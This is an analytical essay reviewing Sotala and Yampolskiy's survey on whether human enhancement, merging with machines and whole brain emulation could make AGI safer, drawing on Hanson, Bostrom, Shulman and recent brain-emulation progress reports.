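An upload might also make AGI safer even if it thought no better or faster than the person it came from. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that an AGI could extrapolate an upload's goals directly from its brain, while the upload provided feedback. They give this idea one sentence and no citation. Turney's proposal to link an AGI to a living brain might allow something similar, though he intended it as a means of control.

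An AGI could question a living volunteer, so the advantage of an upload must be access to the brain. That access would help because, according to the survey's account of the risk, people are often unaware of their own values, and an interview might miss some of them. With an upload, researchers could record all the relevant brain activity in as much detail as they liked. The AGI might infer from these recordings that a woman cares more about privacy than convenience, describe a society that reflects this preference, and revise its inference if she objected.

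But if she doesn't fully know her own values, she may object to a correct inference or approve a mistaken one. Someone has to decide in advance whether the AGI should trust the recordings or what she says. It is also unclear whether "extrapolate" means working out what she wants now or what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer. The survey doesn't settle either question or specify whose brain to use. One upload has one person's values, and a project that scanned a thousand people would need a way to combine their values.

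Above all, the AGI must already be inclined to learn what the upload values and to act on it. Value learning aims to build such a machine. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss it under internal constraints and count it among the most promising approaches in the long term. An upload would give value learning better evidence, even if it ran slowly, as long as it was ready before the AGI was powerful enough to act on a wrong answer.

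## Would merged or uploaded people keep human values?

Merging and uploading appeal to people largely because the resulting minds would start with human motives. If those motives did not survive the change, a hybrid or an upload would be a powerful mind with unknown goals, and might be no safer than one designed from scratch. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss this worry at greater length than any other in their treatment of enhancement, and they present several quite different arguments for it. Some concern what might happen inside one person's mind, while others concern which minds would become common, since a person could keep all their values and still end up in a tiny minority.

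### Would the machine part swamp the human part?

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, argued in 2005 that merging a person with a computer would be pointless because a computer could have far more processing power than a brain. The biological part of the hybrid would hardly matter, and the result would be almost the same as an AGI with no human in it. Kurzweil had made the same argument in 2001. He supported connecting brains directly to computers, but thought this would let people keep up with AGIs for only a couple more decades.

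The brain's share of a merged person's computing could shrink quickly. Suppose a woman's implant does as much computing as her brain at first, and its capacity then doubles every year while her brain's stays the same. After ten years the implant does 1,024 times as much as the brain, whose share of the total has fallen from half to about 0.1 per cent. After twenty years the share is about one part in a million.

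Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that it depends on what the machine part is like. They think it possible in principle to build an extension that has the same basic architecture as the brain and gradually integrates with it, so that the person stays roughly human and keeps her original values. The design comes from an earlier paper, *Coalescing Minds*, in which Sotala and the computer scientist Harri Valpola (2012) called such an extension an exocortex, after the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. They argued that most areas of the cortex use variations of a single procedure. When researchers rerouted the nerves of young kittens so that signals from the eyes reached the area that normally handles sound, that area learned to represent images. If one procedure can handle almost any information, engineers might copy it without first understanding hundreds of others.

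The brain and the exocortex would have to learn to interpret each other's signals, which Sotala and Valpola expected to take months or even years. Memories might then move between them much as they already move between parts of the brain. As the ageing brain declined, the exocortex would take over more of its work, until the person existed mainly in the prosthesis.

The inference that values would survive this comes from the survey, not the paper. It is fairly reasonable, because a mind's architecture affects which values it can adopt. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe, for example, that cult brainwashing is generally ineffective and that most members eventually leave. Adding human-like machinery should therefore disturb a person's values less than adding machinery of another kind. But an exocortex extends only the cortex, and structures beneath it play a large part in fear, hunger and pleasure.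 Nobody has any experience of a brain whose cortex has grown a thousandfold while those structures have not, and the person's motives might change even if every added part worked like the original.

The reply also does not cover people who choose other machinery. Connecting a brain to programs that are very unlike it could change how the brain works. Warwick thinks even smaller differences might produce "cyborg values" that ordinary people do not share. For instance, someone who could exchange thoughts directly with other implant users might come to care less about people who could only talk.

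The biological share of computation is probably the wrong thing to measure. A faithful upload has no biological part, so by de Garis's measure it should be the least human, yet on its first day it wants exactly what the original person wanted. Chalmers expected enhanced people to end up as nonbiological systems, but did not take this as a reason to expect their values to disappear. Whether human values survive depends on how much of the processing works in a human way, whatever it runs on.

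Even that may be the wrong measure, because a small part can direct a large one. The hypothalamus makes up less than one per cent of the brain's weight, but it strongly influences when a person eats, drinks and sleeps. Similarly, a brain that did a thousandth of the computing might still set the goals for the rest. But it would have to rely on the rest for its information. If the machine part decided which options to present and how to describe them, the woman with the implant might approve every decision without really making any of them. De Garis's figure is therefore a reason to worry about control, but it does not show that control has been lost.

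### Handing skills over to modules

A hybrid could also keep its goals but lose consciousness. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, explored how "freewheeling" evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent organisation while eliminating the things people care about. In one scenario that Sotala and Yampolskiy take from him, people outsource their skills to external modules that are not conscious. A negotiator might start with a module that calculates what each side can afford. Later she lets modules read the other side's mood, choose her words and decide which offers to accept. Each step makes her more successful, so negotiators who refuse the modules lose business to her. In the end the modules do everything and she no longer experiences anything, although the contracts may be the ones she would have wanted. Uploads who kept their minds whole would similarly lose out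 to those who replaced parts of theirs with modules.

Nobody could detect this by watching people, since their behaviour would, if anything, improve. The loss is that no one would be there to enjoy the results. In de Garis's scenario, by contrast, the worry is that the hybrid acts like a machine.

Sotala and Yampolskiy do not reply separately to this scenario, but it has two weak points. First, it needs competition so harsh that nobody can keep a skill just because they enjoy it. People already outsource arithmetic and navigation, and they tend to give up the parts of a task that they enjoy least. A negotiator who liked conversation could keep doing it herself as long as she could get by while being somewhat less efficient. Second, the scenario needs unconscious modules to be better or cheaper than conscious ones. No one knows whether they would be, because there is no agreed account of which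 processes are conscious.

An exocortex might avoid the problem by taking part in the same processes of attention as the brain. But Sotala and Valpola decline to explain why those processes come with experience, so they cannot guarantee that the exocortex would have any. They also point out that people are unaware of where in the brain their thinking happens, and infer that having an exocortex do part of it "would not feel like anything in particular". This would make the prosthesis comfortable to live with, but a person might also not notice if a module took over some of her thinking without producing experience.

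Uploads could change themselves more directly, by editing their own minds. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention this only briefly, as a new kind of danger. Suppose an upload removes her capacity for boredom in order to finish a long project. Afterward she may see no reason to restore it, because the part of her that would have objected is gone. This could happen without any rival or any pressure to work harder. As a precaution, she could save a copy of herself before the edit and let the copy judge the result. She would have to give the copy authority to reverse the edit beforehand, because afterward she might no longer want to.

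### Copying the people who are willing

Robin Hanson's argument does not require anyone's mind to change. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined an uploaded contract lawyer with no particular feelings about whether there should be more of her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, and she agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. The copy needs no childhood or training, and it can borrow money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Lawyers who reason like this will keep making copies, "if not forcibly prevented", until wages fall to about the lowest any of them will accept. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, and a large fraction of the profession may be copies of one lawyer.

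Sotala and Valpola consider a worker who is only a tenth of a percentage point better than the next best and doesn't object to unlimited copying. Every employer might choose that worker, who could then have millions of times as many copies as the runner-up.

The same thing would happen to the population's values, even if no upload ever changed its own. Suppose that one per cent of uploads accept copying and double their numbers in each period, while the other 99 per cent do not copy themselves. After seven periods the copiers are already a majority. After ten, each original copier has become 1,024, and copiers make up about 91 per cent of the population.

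Human populations change much more slowly than populations of uploads could. Hanson gave the example of the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. If all the children survived and had families of the same size, the group would grow to four and a half times its size in a generation. Hanson thought the world was changing too fast for such selection to have much effect on human values. Uploads could multiply as fast as factories could build their hardware and lenders could find the money. Lenders would speed up the change further by looking for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who would be most likely to repay.

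Hanson made some definite predictions about the winners. They would value life even when it was hard. If a copy ran out of money and lost its hardware, they would regard this as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party. They would have few children, because a baby costs a great deal and an adult copy can start work at once. They would not copy themselves recklessly, since those who did would be numerous for a while but would fall behind in wealth. Selection would instead favour whatever gave a family of copies the best financial return in the long run, and so would eliminate "frills" that did not pay for themselves. (He thought that someone might also try to produce suitable values with drugs or torture, restarting the same mind after each attempt. He did not recommend this, and suspected that people already vary enough to make it unnecessary.)

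Bostrom observed that humour, love, literature and parenting give human life much of its meaning, and that they developed because they once helped people survive and reproduce. In a world of uploads, they might stop being useful and gradually disappear.

Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at MIRI's predecessor, extended the argument to groups. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he argued that selection would favour groups of related uploads whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared such groups to the social insects. A firm that needs a thousand accountants for one day, for example, could make a thousand copies of one accountant in the morning and delete them in the evening, keeping the original. This works only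 if the copies do not mind, so the firm will choose an accountant who does not regard the loss of one copy as death. An accountant who insisted on a long life for every copy would cost more in hardware. The likely result is a world with a great many short-lived minds, even if it is only somewhat more efficient than a world with fewer, longer lives.

Shulman thought superorganisms might increase the risk of someone overriding human values, because they would be both capable and well coordinated, but might also make global coordination problems easier to solve. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson treated the paper as a supporting argument for a view he associated with Yudkowsky's institute, that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world. If one superorganism did defeat all the others, the competition that produced it would end, and its values at that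 moment might last for a very long time.

### Is a change of values a bad thing?

Sotala and Yampolskiy write that such changes are "not necessarily a bad, or even a very novel, development". They cite a 2012 article in which Hanson wrote that the values of older and younger generations have often conflicted, and compared this to a conflict between humans and AGIs. Most people today would probably not want their great-grandparents' values to still be in force, and they have no obvious right to impose their own on the future.

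The fact that earlier generations survived changes in their values is not strong evidence about uploads. Those generations changed their minds about religion, politics and marriage, but they still needed food and company, and most still raised children. Uploads could lose needs as basic as these, and according to Hanson's own earlier work, they could lose them much faster than human values have ever changed.

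Hanson also proposed relying on law. The young do not rob retired people, even though they could if they acted together. He hoped that humans and AGIs would both have reasons to uphold a legal system that protected everyone's property. In his upload scenario, people who did not copy themselves could also stop working and grow richer if they owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads. They would leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". In the example above, the 99 per cent are as numerous after ten periods as before, but make up a smaller share of the population.

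That is enough only if the copies go on respecting property. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that AGIs would keep humans around once humans had almost no power, since the AGIs might take what humans owned. The same doubt applies to uploads whose values have moved a long way from ours. Hanson thought the best protection was to let uploads live, work and trade with everyone else. He pointed out that short people do not rise up and kill the tall, some of whom are their best friends, while revolts are more common among slaves and other segregated classes. But the evolved uploads, unlike short people, might not have the same kinds of needs as the people around them.

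Sotala and Yampolskiy list every suggested effect of uploading on values, "even if they are not obviously negative", and leave readers to decide which are worrying. They say only that some outcomes would be catastrophic, such as the loss of nearly everything with intrinsic value. They are less detached when answering writers like de Garis, who suggested that it might not matter if AGIs replaced humanity. They reply that much about today's humans is worth preserving. If so, it is also worth preserving from slow change among uploads, and a reader might have expected them to say how much change they would accept.

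### Minds that join together

All of these arguments rest on the assumption that values belong to separate people, which Sotala and Valpola also questioned. They described how minds might coalesce if enough connections ran between their brains. The two halves of a normal brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. When surgeons cut these fibres, two conscious minds seem to result, each with its own knowledge and preferences. Connecting two brains might instead combine two minds into one. This would probably take at least millions of connections, whereas one well-known implant of the time, which let a paralysed patient control a robotic hand, had 96 electrodes.

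People might have good reasons to merge their minds. An economist joined to a physicist could notice a connection between their subjects that neither would have known to ask about. Merged partners could not cheat each other or leave each other to do the work. If such advantages were large, uploads who did not care about remaining distinct would outcompete those who did, and most humans might eventually cease to be individuals in any real sense.

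The effect on their values is less clear. Sotala and Valpola suggest that two minds might merge as a kind of trade, with the new mind pursuing both sets of goals. Someone devoted to Finland's economy could merge fairly easily with someone devoted to Sweden's, because the two aims rarely conflict. In the long run, though, open-ended goals would have an advantage over specific ones. A mind that wanted only to replicate, for example, would be freer to act than one that had to protect a particular landmark. Merging might also produce unpredictable preferences that neither person had before.

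They leave open whether memories and skills can move from one mind to another without values moving too. If so, people could share knowledge and still want different things. Otherwise, someone who imported a general's knowledge of strategy might also acquire some of his liking for war.

Coalescing might remain rare for several reasons. Many people want to keep their identity or their secrets, and even willing partners would need to trust each other. An enemy could build a flawed mind on purpose and send it to join a rival group. Legislatures might restrict the practice, although Sotala and Valpola thought a law would achieve little if the advantages were great and enforcement was difficult.

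### Theft and tampering

An upload could also lose its values to an attacker. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an attacker who seizes the computer running an upload and replaces the upload with a copy of a mind loyal to the attacker. With enough stolen personal information, the copy might pass for the original. A flaw in widely used software might let the attacker do this to very many people at once. They refer readers to Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg's preliminary analysis of information security in a world of uploads.

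As early as 1994, Hanson worried that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, millions of copies might be "tortured into working as slaves". He expected this risk to make uploads rather paranoid. They might prefer physical bodies with skulls that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in, and they might hesitate to travel as data without strong cryptography.

This danger matters especially for uploads that are supposed to protect everyone else from AGIs. Their good character would not prevent them from being replaced, and an AGI might be better than any human at finding a flaw in the software. Better security would reduce this risk but would not prevent selection, which doesn't require a break-in.

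### Does it matter who the upload is?

Sotala and Yampolskiy set consciousness and personal identity aside because uploads who guarded against AGIs would be useful either way. That holds only while there are still people to protect. If everyone has been uploaded, or if Bostrom's modules have replaced everyone's experience, the protection benefits someone only if those who remain are conscious. Beliefs about identity also affect which values become common, whichever theory is correct, because uploads who think a copy's death is their own will refuse the treatment Shulman describes, while those who don't will multiply. These questions have not become easier since. Häggström (2021), in *Aspects of Mind Uploading*, reviewed them together with the likely effects on society and found it "as unclear as ever" whether anyone ought to pursue the technology.

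### Which arguments apply to implants?

Several of the arguments apply to only some kinds of enhancement, and several assume that nobody restrains competition.

| Argument | Does it apply to implants? | Does it apply to uploads? | Does it assume free competition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine part swamps the human part | Yes | Only if the upload adds parts unlike a human brain | No, though rivalry is a reason to keep upgrading |
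| Unconscious modules replace skills | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People edit their own minds | Barely | Yes | No |
| Copying favours unusual values | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minds coalesce | Yes, with millions of connections | Yes, and more easily | Only for the claim that it would spread |
| Attackers steal or alter a mind | An attacker might tamper with the device, but could not copy the person | Yes | No |

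A memory drug escapes nearly all of them. Someone with an implant cannot be copied, so implants avoid the selection that Hanson and Shulman describe, but they are the case de Garis had in mind. An upload has the opposite problem. It can start as an exact copy of a human mind, and the ease of copying is then what threatens its values. (Bostrom later raised the corruption of motives as a difficulty for his own plan to enhance a trustworthy mind.)

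Rules could in principle prevent outcomes that depend on free competition. If the law allowed each upload in the earlier example no more than ten copies, counting the original, the willing one per cent would level off at about 9 per cent of the population instead of 91. But the rule would have to be enforced everywhere. Hanson expected that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay uploading until some country allowed it, and that people might make copies secretly even under a world government. He preferred to tax uploads and their copies and to compensate people who lost out from uploading. A tax would slow copying, but those willing to work for the least would still have an advantage.

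Sotala and Yampolskiy see the same obstacle to regulating AGI research, where a single nation's refusal might lead to catastrophe. A society that relied on uploads to avoid controlling AGI worldwide might therefore have to control uploads worldwide.

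## Could enhancement arrive before AGI, and could it keep pace?

Even an upload that kept every human value would be little use against a dangerous AGI if it arrived ten years after the AGI, or if it arrived first but fell behind within a month. Arriving first and keeping pace are separate problems. Sotala and Yampolskiy had doubts about both, though they gave arguments on each side.

### The bird and the house

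In a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) treated AI as one way for people to get beyond the limits of human intelligence, and thought they would end up choosing it. He expected building AI to be easier than enhancing humans, just as he expected it to be "easier to build a 747 from scratch" than to scale up a living bird or attach jet engines to one.

In this comparison, scaling up the bird corresponds to a drug or genetic change that makes the brain itself work better, and adding jet engines corresponds to merging with machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy retell the comparison with a bird that has to carry passengers, and they also apply it to uploading.

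The comparison with flight depends on there being principles that engineers can use without copying a bird. A wing produces lift whether or not it has feathers. If intelligence is similar, designers can select the principles that matter and implement them in ways that need little computing power on ordinary computers, while anyone who works on a living brain is constrained by its neurons, blood supply and skull. The comparison also assumes that the bird itself doesn't matter. An airline only wants to move passengers, but people who consider enhancement usually want to survive the change themselves. This doesn't affect which technology comes first, but it explains why people might still want enhancement even if it is slower.

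The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* extends the comparison by listing things that birds do and flying machines do not, such as growing new feathers and responding by instinct to tiny eddies in the air. Aeroplanes fly without these abilities, so the complexity of brains does not show that an AI must be complicated in the same ways. One speaker in the essay's dialogue suggests that a neural network's size and training time matter most. If that is right, engineers might build an AGI without discovering many principles of intelligence. Yudkowsky would have considered this dangerous, since he thought that building a safe AI required a thorough understanding of intelligence.

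Sotala and Yampolskiy answer the bird analogy with one about houses. Someone who wants a sturdy house but knows nothing about architecture may do better to copy an existing one than to design a new one. Copying a brain might likewise be easier than working out how to build a mind.

For this to work, the copier must see everything that holds the house up and have suitable materials. He doesn't need to know why a beam is where it is, but he does need to know that the beam matters and the paint colour doesn't. If steel rods hidden in the walls hold up the original, a copy without them may look perfect and still fall down.

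Both analogies could be right because they concern different tasks. In Yudkowsky's, a bird has to become much better at flying, while in the other, a second house only has to be as good as the first. Copying a brain might be easier than designing a mind, but improving the copy might still be harder than improving a machine.

A careful copier also learns some architecture along the way. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, pointed out that researchers who worked out the algorithms in pieces of the brain might use them to build an AGI before anyone emulated a particular person. Work towards emulation could then bring AGI forward. (Bostrom took up the further question of whether people should want emulation to come first.)

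### What the 2008 roadmap required

The house analogy has a more technical counterpart in the 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom wrote for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute after a 2007 workshop. They called it an important hypothesis that a brain can be emulated without understanding the whole system. Emulation would require a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules that change its state from moment to moment. For example, the database might record the strength of a connection between two neurons, and a rule would give the second neuron's response when the first one fires.

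Sandberg and Bostrom thought that people might learn everything about the brain's parts and still not see how they produce intelligence. But they thought that emulating a brain would still require theories to recognise which data were relevant, and some understanding of the brain's larger-scale behaviour to test whether a simulation was working.

They arranged the possible achievements in a hierarchy. The lowest levels are an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two, none of which is an emulation. A functional emulation would show basic activity of the right kind, such as sleeping and waking states. A "species generic" emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and the capacity to learn. An individual emulation would resemble one particular brain more than any other and keep most of its memories and skills.

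Most of the potential benefits of uploading discussed in the survey require emulations of specific people. A project that uploads a research team would choose its members for what they know and how much others trust them. A generic emulation, which would not copy any particular person, would lack their knowledge and track record. It would be closer to a human-like AGI than to an enhanced person.

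The main uncertainty was how much detail an emulation must include. A program that emulates an old computer copies the stored bits and how the machine processes them, but ignores the electronics underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that brains would also have a level below which the details stop mattering, but nobody knew where it was. A simple model treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. A more detailed one divides the neuron into compartments, each with its own electrical behaviour, and a still more detailed one includes the chemistry. Simulating every particle would probably be enough, but Sandberg and Bostrom considered this excessive because thought and behaviour seem to depend on larger structures.

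The level of detail affects how much computing power an emulation needs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating one mouse neuron, modelled as either a single point or five compartments, takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each needed as much as a mouse neuron, the whole brain would need roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and one to three petabytes of memory. That processing speed is around the top of the range that Sotala and Yampolskiy quoted. A model that had to follow individual molecules could need vastly more.

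The main hardware bottlenecks in simulating a brain are now memory and the rate at which processors can exchange data, rather than arithmetic speed. A single modern graphics processor can do the arithmetic for a simplified mouse brain, but it has at most 288 gigabytes of memory, and the simulation needs one or two terabytes.

### What AI researchers thought of emulation

In a 2012–2013 questionnaire reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents could choose as many of the seventeen options as they liked.

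| Group | Who received the questionnaire | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 |
| AGI | Participants in two conferences on AGI in December 2012 | 72 of 111 |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 |
| TOP100 | The hundred most cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 |

Whole brain emulation and evolutionary algorithms each drew 29.0 per cent of respondents. Cognitive science came first with 47.9 per cent, and 39.6 per cent chose artificial neural networks. The groups disagreed most about emulation, which 46 per cent of the AGI group chose and nobody in the TOP100 group did.

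The overall figure therefore depends heavily on who replied. Of the 72 respondents from the AGI conferences, 46 per cent, or 33 people, chose emulation, and they made up about two thirds of everyone who did. Müller and Bostrom had organised one of the two conferences and hosted the other, and people who attend a conference on AGI usually already think that ambitious routes to it deserve attention. But the most cited authors were not neutral judges of emulation either, since most of them worked on technical AI and emulation belongs largely to neuroscience. According to the PT-AI results page, 107 of the survey's 170 respondents came from computer science and only three from biology, physiology or neuroscience.

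Müller and Bostrom also did not ask respondents what would come first. Someone who expected AGI in 2040 and emulation in 2060 would have had no reason to choose emulation, nor would someone who thought emulation would arrive early but contribute little to other machines. Müller and Bostrom attached little significance to the particular options.

They also printed results from a 2006 poll, taken at a conference at Dartmouth College, that asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Of the 110 people who answered, 40 per cent said it would take more than fifty years and 14 per cent said it would never happen. Someone who accepted the roadmap's hypothesis could agree with either group and still expect emulation much sooner, because emulation would not require that understanding.

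### Why an upload might fall behind

If emulation does come first, an upload can run faster on better hardware and its owner can make more copies, without anyone understanding how the mind works. Improving the quality of its thinking is harder. Sotala argued in 2012 that many advantages of digital minds depend on their being easy to modify, which human minds may not be.

Engineers design software so that they can change it later, dividing a program into parts and specifying how those parts interact. A programmer can replace the route-finding routine in a navigation program without changing the part that draws the map. The brain did not evolve to be easy to modify in this way. One region may contribute to many abilities, so a change intended to improve memory might also disturb sleep or mood. Moravec had doubts about uploads in 1992 for a related reason. He argued that the human mind evolved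 for a physical environment, while its rivals would be made for a digital one.

If people can copy a brain without understanding it, emulation could arrive earlier, but its makers would not know how to improve the resulting mind. Similarly, a man who copied his house without understanding its structure would not know which walls could bear the weight of another floor.

Recent AI makes the contrast less sharp than it looked in 2012. Training a large neural network sets billions of numbers that no programmer wrote, and editing them by hand is much harder than replacing a routine in a conventional program. Developers can instead train a larger or better designed successor. That option is much less useful for uploads, because a successor trained from scratch would be a different mind, and the reason to use an upload was that it was a particular person with familiar motives.

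Shulman answered the modifiability argument by arguing that uploads could experiment on copies of themselves. They would not need a theory of the brain if they could try many changes and keep the ones that worked. Suppose a team makes 1,000 copies of one member, alters each slightly, and finds one that thinks one per cent better. It starts the next round from that copy. Seventy rounds of such gains would double the original's ability. If each round took two weeks of the copies' time and they ran at 100 times human speed, all seventy would take about ten days.

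The example is optimistic about uploads, since there may not always be another improvement to find. Two weeks of tests would reveal a copy that had become confused, but might miss one whose loyalties had begun to shift. Each round would also leave the team with 999 unsuccessful copies, who would be people if uploads are conscious. An AGI could run the same kind of experiment on its own copies, and its developers might have fewer scruples about it. Trial and error could therefore improve uploads without giving them an obvious advantage over AGI.

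Uploads could still be ahead when the first AGI appears. An early AGI might be only about as capable as a person, and a large population of fast uploads who already controlled much of the world's computing power might hold it off for a while. How long they could do so depends on how quickly machines improve after reaching the human level. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. On those estimates, uploads would probably have a few years to do something useful, but could not count on several decades.

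People who kept their biological brains would have less time. The post that Shulman was answering, *We have to Upgrade*, describes a race to upgrade people before they lose control of AI, and expresses the hope that brain–computer interfaces would let them become part of a much larger mind. Shulman replied that the available enhancements would not let anyone keep up with AGI for more than a few weeks or months. He argued that AI research would keep improving the machine half of the hybrid while the brain stayed much the same, until the hybrid was basically an AI. De Garis had reached the same conclusion from the brain's limited processing power, but Shulman's argument depends only on the machine half improving faster than the brain.

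### How far emulation has come

By September 2025, nobody had emulated the whole brain of any species to the standard that Zanichelli and colleagues set. They require a model to include at least 90 per cent of the brain's neurons and to reproduce the internal causes of the brain's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Progress was greatest in very small animals.

| Animal | Largest map of the wiring | What simulations could do |
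|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete adult brains, male and female | Predict neural responses and the circuits behind feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, with researchers still checking the tracing | Reproduce the response to a moving visual scene |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2 per cent of the brain | Run detailed pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
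| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007 per cent of the brain | Run human-scale networks of simplified neurons as a test of the hardware |

The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected connections. In the human sample, researchers identified about 16,000 cells but fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons. Human-scale simulations can be misleading. They show that computers can handle a network of roughly the right size, but nobody has the wiring of a human brain to put into it.

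A complete map of a human brain would be about 1.4 million times as large as the present sample. If the largest map doubled in size every year, reaching that size would take about twenty years. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first roundworm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. That figure may be too low unless the methods improve a great deal, because mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated than those of a young fish. The images would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, though the best compression has reduced storage by up to 128 times.

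Improvement on that scale is possible. Zanichelli and colleagues see no fundamental physical barrier to mapping a mammal's brain, because preserved tissue can be kept for as long as the imaging takes. Much of the recent fall in cost came from AI that traces neurons through the images, so faster progress in AI also speeds up this part of emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding might substantially speed up progress.

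Recording activity in a living brain is harder. Researchers have followed activity in about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a roundworm's neurons. In mice they have recorded about a million neurons at once, roughly one per cent of the brain, but the method is too slow to catch many individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent full recordings of mammalian brains for the foreseeable future.

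A future project would therefore have to infer much of what a human brain's neurons do from their structure, and nobody yet knows how. The usual imaging method, electron microscopy, shows which neurons connect but very little about the molecules that determine how strongly they affect one another. In the house-copying analogy, the copier has a floor plan that does not distinguish concrete from plaster. This is a more serious problem for the analogy than a shortage of computing power, because the copier may not be able to see what he is supposed to copy. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to work out how structure relates to function in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure both, and then apply the results to mammals.

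Implants face some of the same limits. The best electrode probes record several thousand neurons at once, up from a few hundred in 2008, but that is less than one in ten million of a person's neurons. In people, researchers can record this finely only in clinical settings and from very small volumes of brain. A few signals may be enough to move a cursor, but Shulman doubted that even connections carrying many more signals would make a healthy person much more intelligent. He thought the bottleneck was how fast people think, rather than how fast they can exchange information with a machine. Much of the variation in human ability also arises during early brain development, which is over by the time an adult receives an implant.

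Companies already sell AI systems that write software and answer questions on a very wide range of subjects. People disagree about how close these systems are to AGI, but none of them is a copy of a brain. Yudkowsky's expectation about which would arrive first looks much better now than it could have in 2008, when neither approach had produced much.

### What late or modest enhancement could still do

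If AGI comes first, enhancement can no longer give people parity with it when they most need it. Enhancement could still be useful, because some of the survey's other purposes for it do not require parity. Shulman accepted that cognitive enhancement could help if many people had it before AGI, mainly by improving early decisions such as how to make the first AGIs safe, but he expected very little of it to be ready in time.

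Some uses of brain–computer interfaces don't depend on making people more intelligent. Shulman suggested that they might let American and Chinese leaders check whether the other was telling the truth about an AGI treaty. He was much less keen on connecting an AGI to a brain to make it safe, an idea close to Turney's proposal. If people don't trust an AGI, they shouldn't let it read and alter their brains, and if it is trying to help them, it can understand what they want from ordinary speech.

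AGI might also come first and lead to uploading. Shulman thought an advanced AGI could develop whole brain emulation quickly, and that this was a relatively promising project to attempt with early AGIs. The uploads could then help with whatever came next. But people would already have to trust the AGI that made the uploads, or be able to check its work, so uploading could not replace the effort to make the first AGIs safe.

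People can also partly choose whether enhancement or AGI arrives first. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends investing in human enhancement after a shutdown of AI development. Yudkowsky had expected AGI to come first, and this plan would stop people from building it while others worked on enhancement. The page describes enhancement as the most promising of several things to try, and argues that enhanced people would pose no major alignment problem because they would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. It also describes the plan's success as very uncertain. The shutdown would have to last as long as enhancement took, which Shulman estimated at decades for genetic methods, including embryo selection.

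## Did the survey judge enhancement insufficient?

Sotala and Yampolskiy judged that uploading would probably not be enough by itself. They did not say this about enhancement as a whole, which they listed among the proposals they thought most promising. Their judgment is spread over several passages, some more favorable than others.

### From the introduction to the conclusion

The introduction names five proposals as the most promising in the medium term: regulation, merging with machines, confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses. An Oracle AI is an AGI that only answers questions. A motivational weakness is a feature of an AGI's goals that makes it easier to control, such as a strong preference for rewards that come soon. The list follows the order of the survey's sections, so merging's position doesn't mean it was ranked second. For the long term, the introduction names only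 value learning and human-like architectures.

Sotala and Yampolskiy do not define "medium term". Judging by their conclusion, a long-term proposal is one that might eventually guarantee the safety of AGIs that act freely, and a medium-term proposal helps people reach that point. So they could call merging promising and also think it would not be enough, without contradicting themselves.

The passage headed "our view" is almost entirely about uploading, which the survey ranks above every other kind of enhancement because it avoids the difficulties of altering a living body. For example, researchers could change any part of an uploaded brain instantly, without slow and possibly dangerous surgery. The survey then raises four problems with uploading and qualifies each one. Work on uploading might produce AGI first, but would not necessarily speed up AGI research very much. Evolution among uploads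 might go badly, but perhaps less badly than it seemed at the time. Uploads might be untrustworthy, but people might find ways to make them more reliable. Finally, AGIs would probably outperform uploads in every field eventually, and the survey offers only the hope that uploads could help control unsafe AGIs until someone built safe ones. It concludes that uploading "might still turn out to be a useful tool".

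The survey's conclusion is less enthusiastic. It says that confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses have promise in helping people create safer AGIs, while regulation and enhancement could "somewhat reduce" the risk. Its best-known verdict, a few paragraphs later, is that uploading by itself is "probably not a sufficient solution". Quoted alone, this sounds like a rejection, but the next sentence says that uploading could reduce AGIs' initial advantages, so that people could use other responses more effectively.

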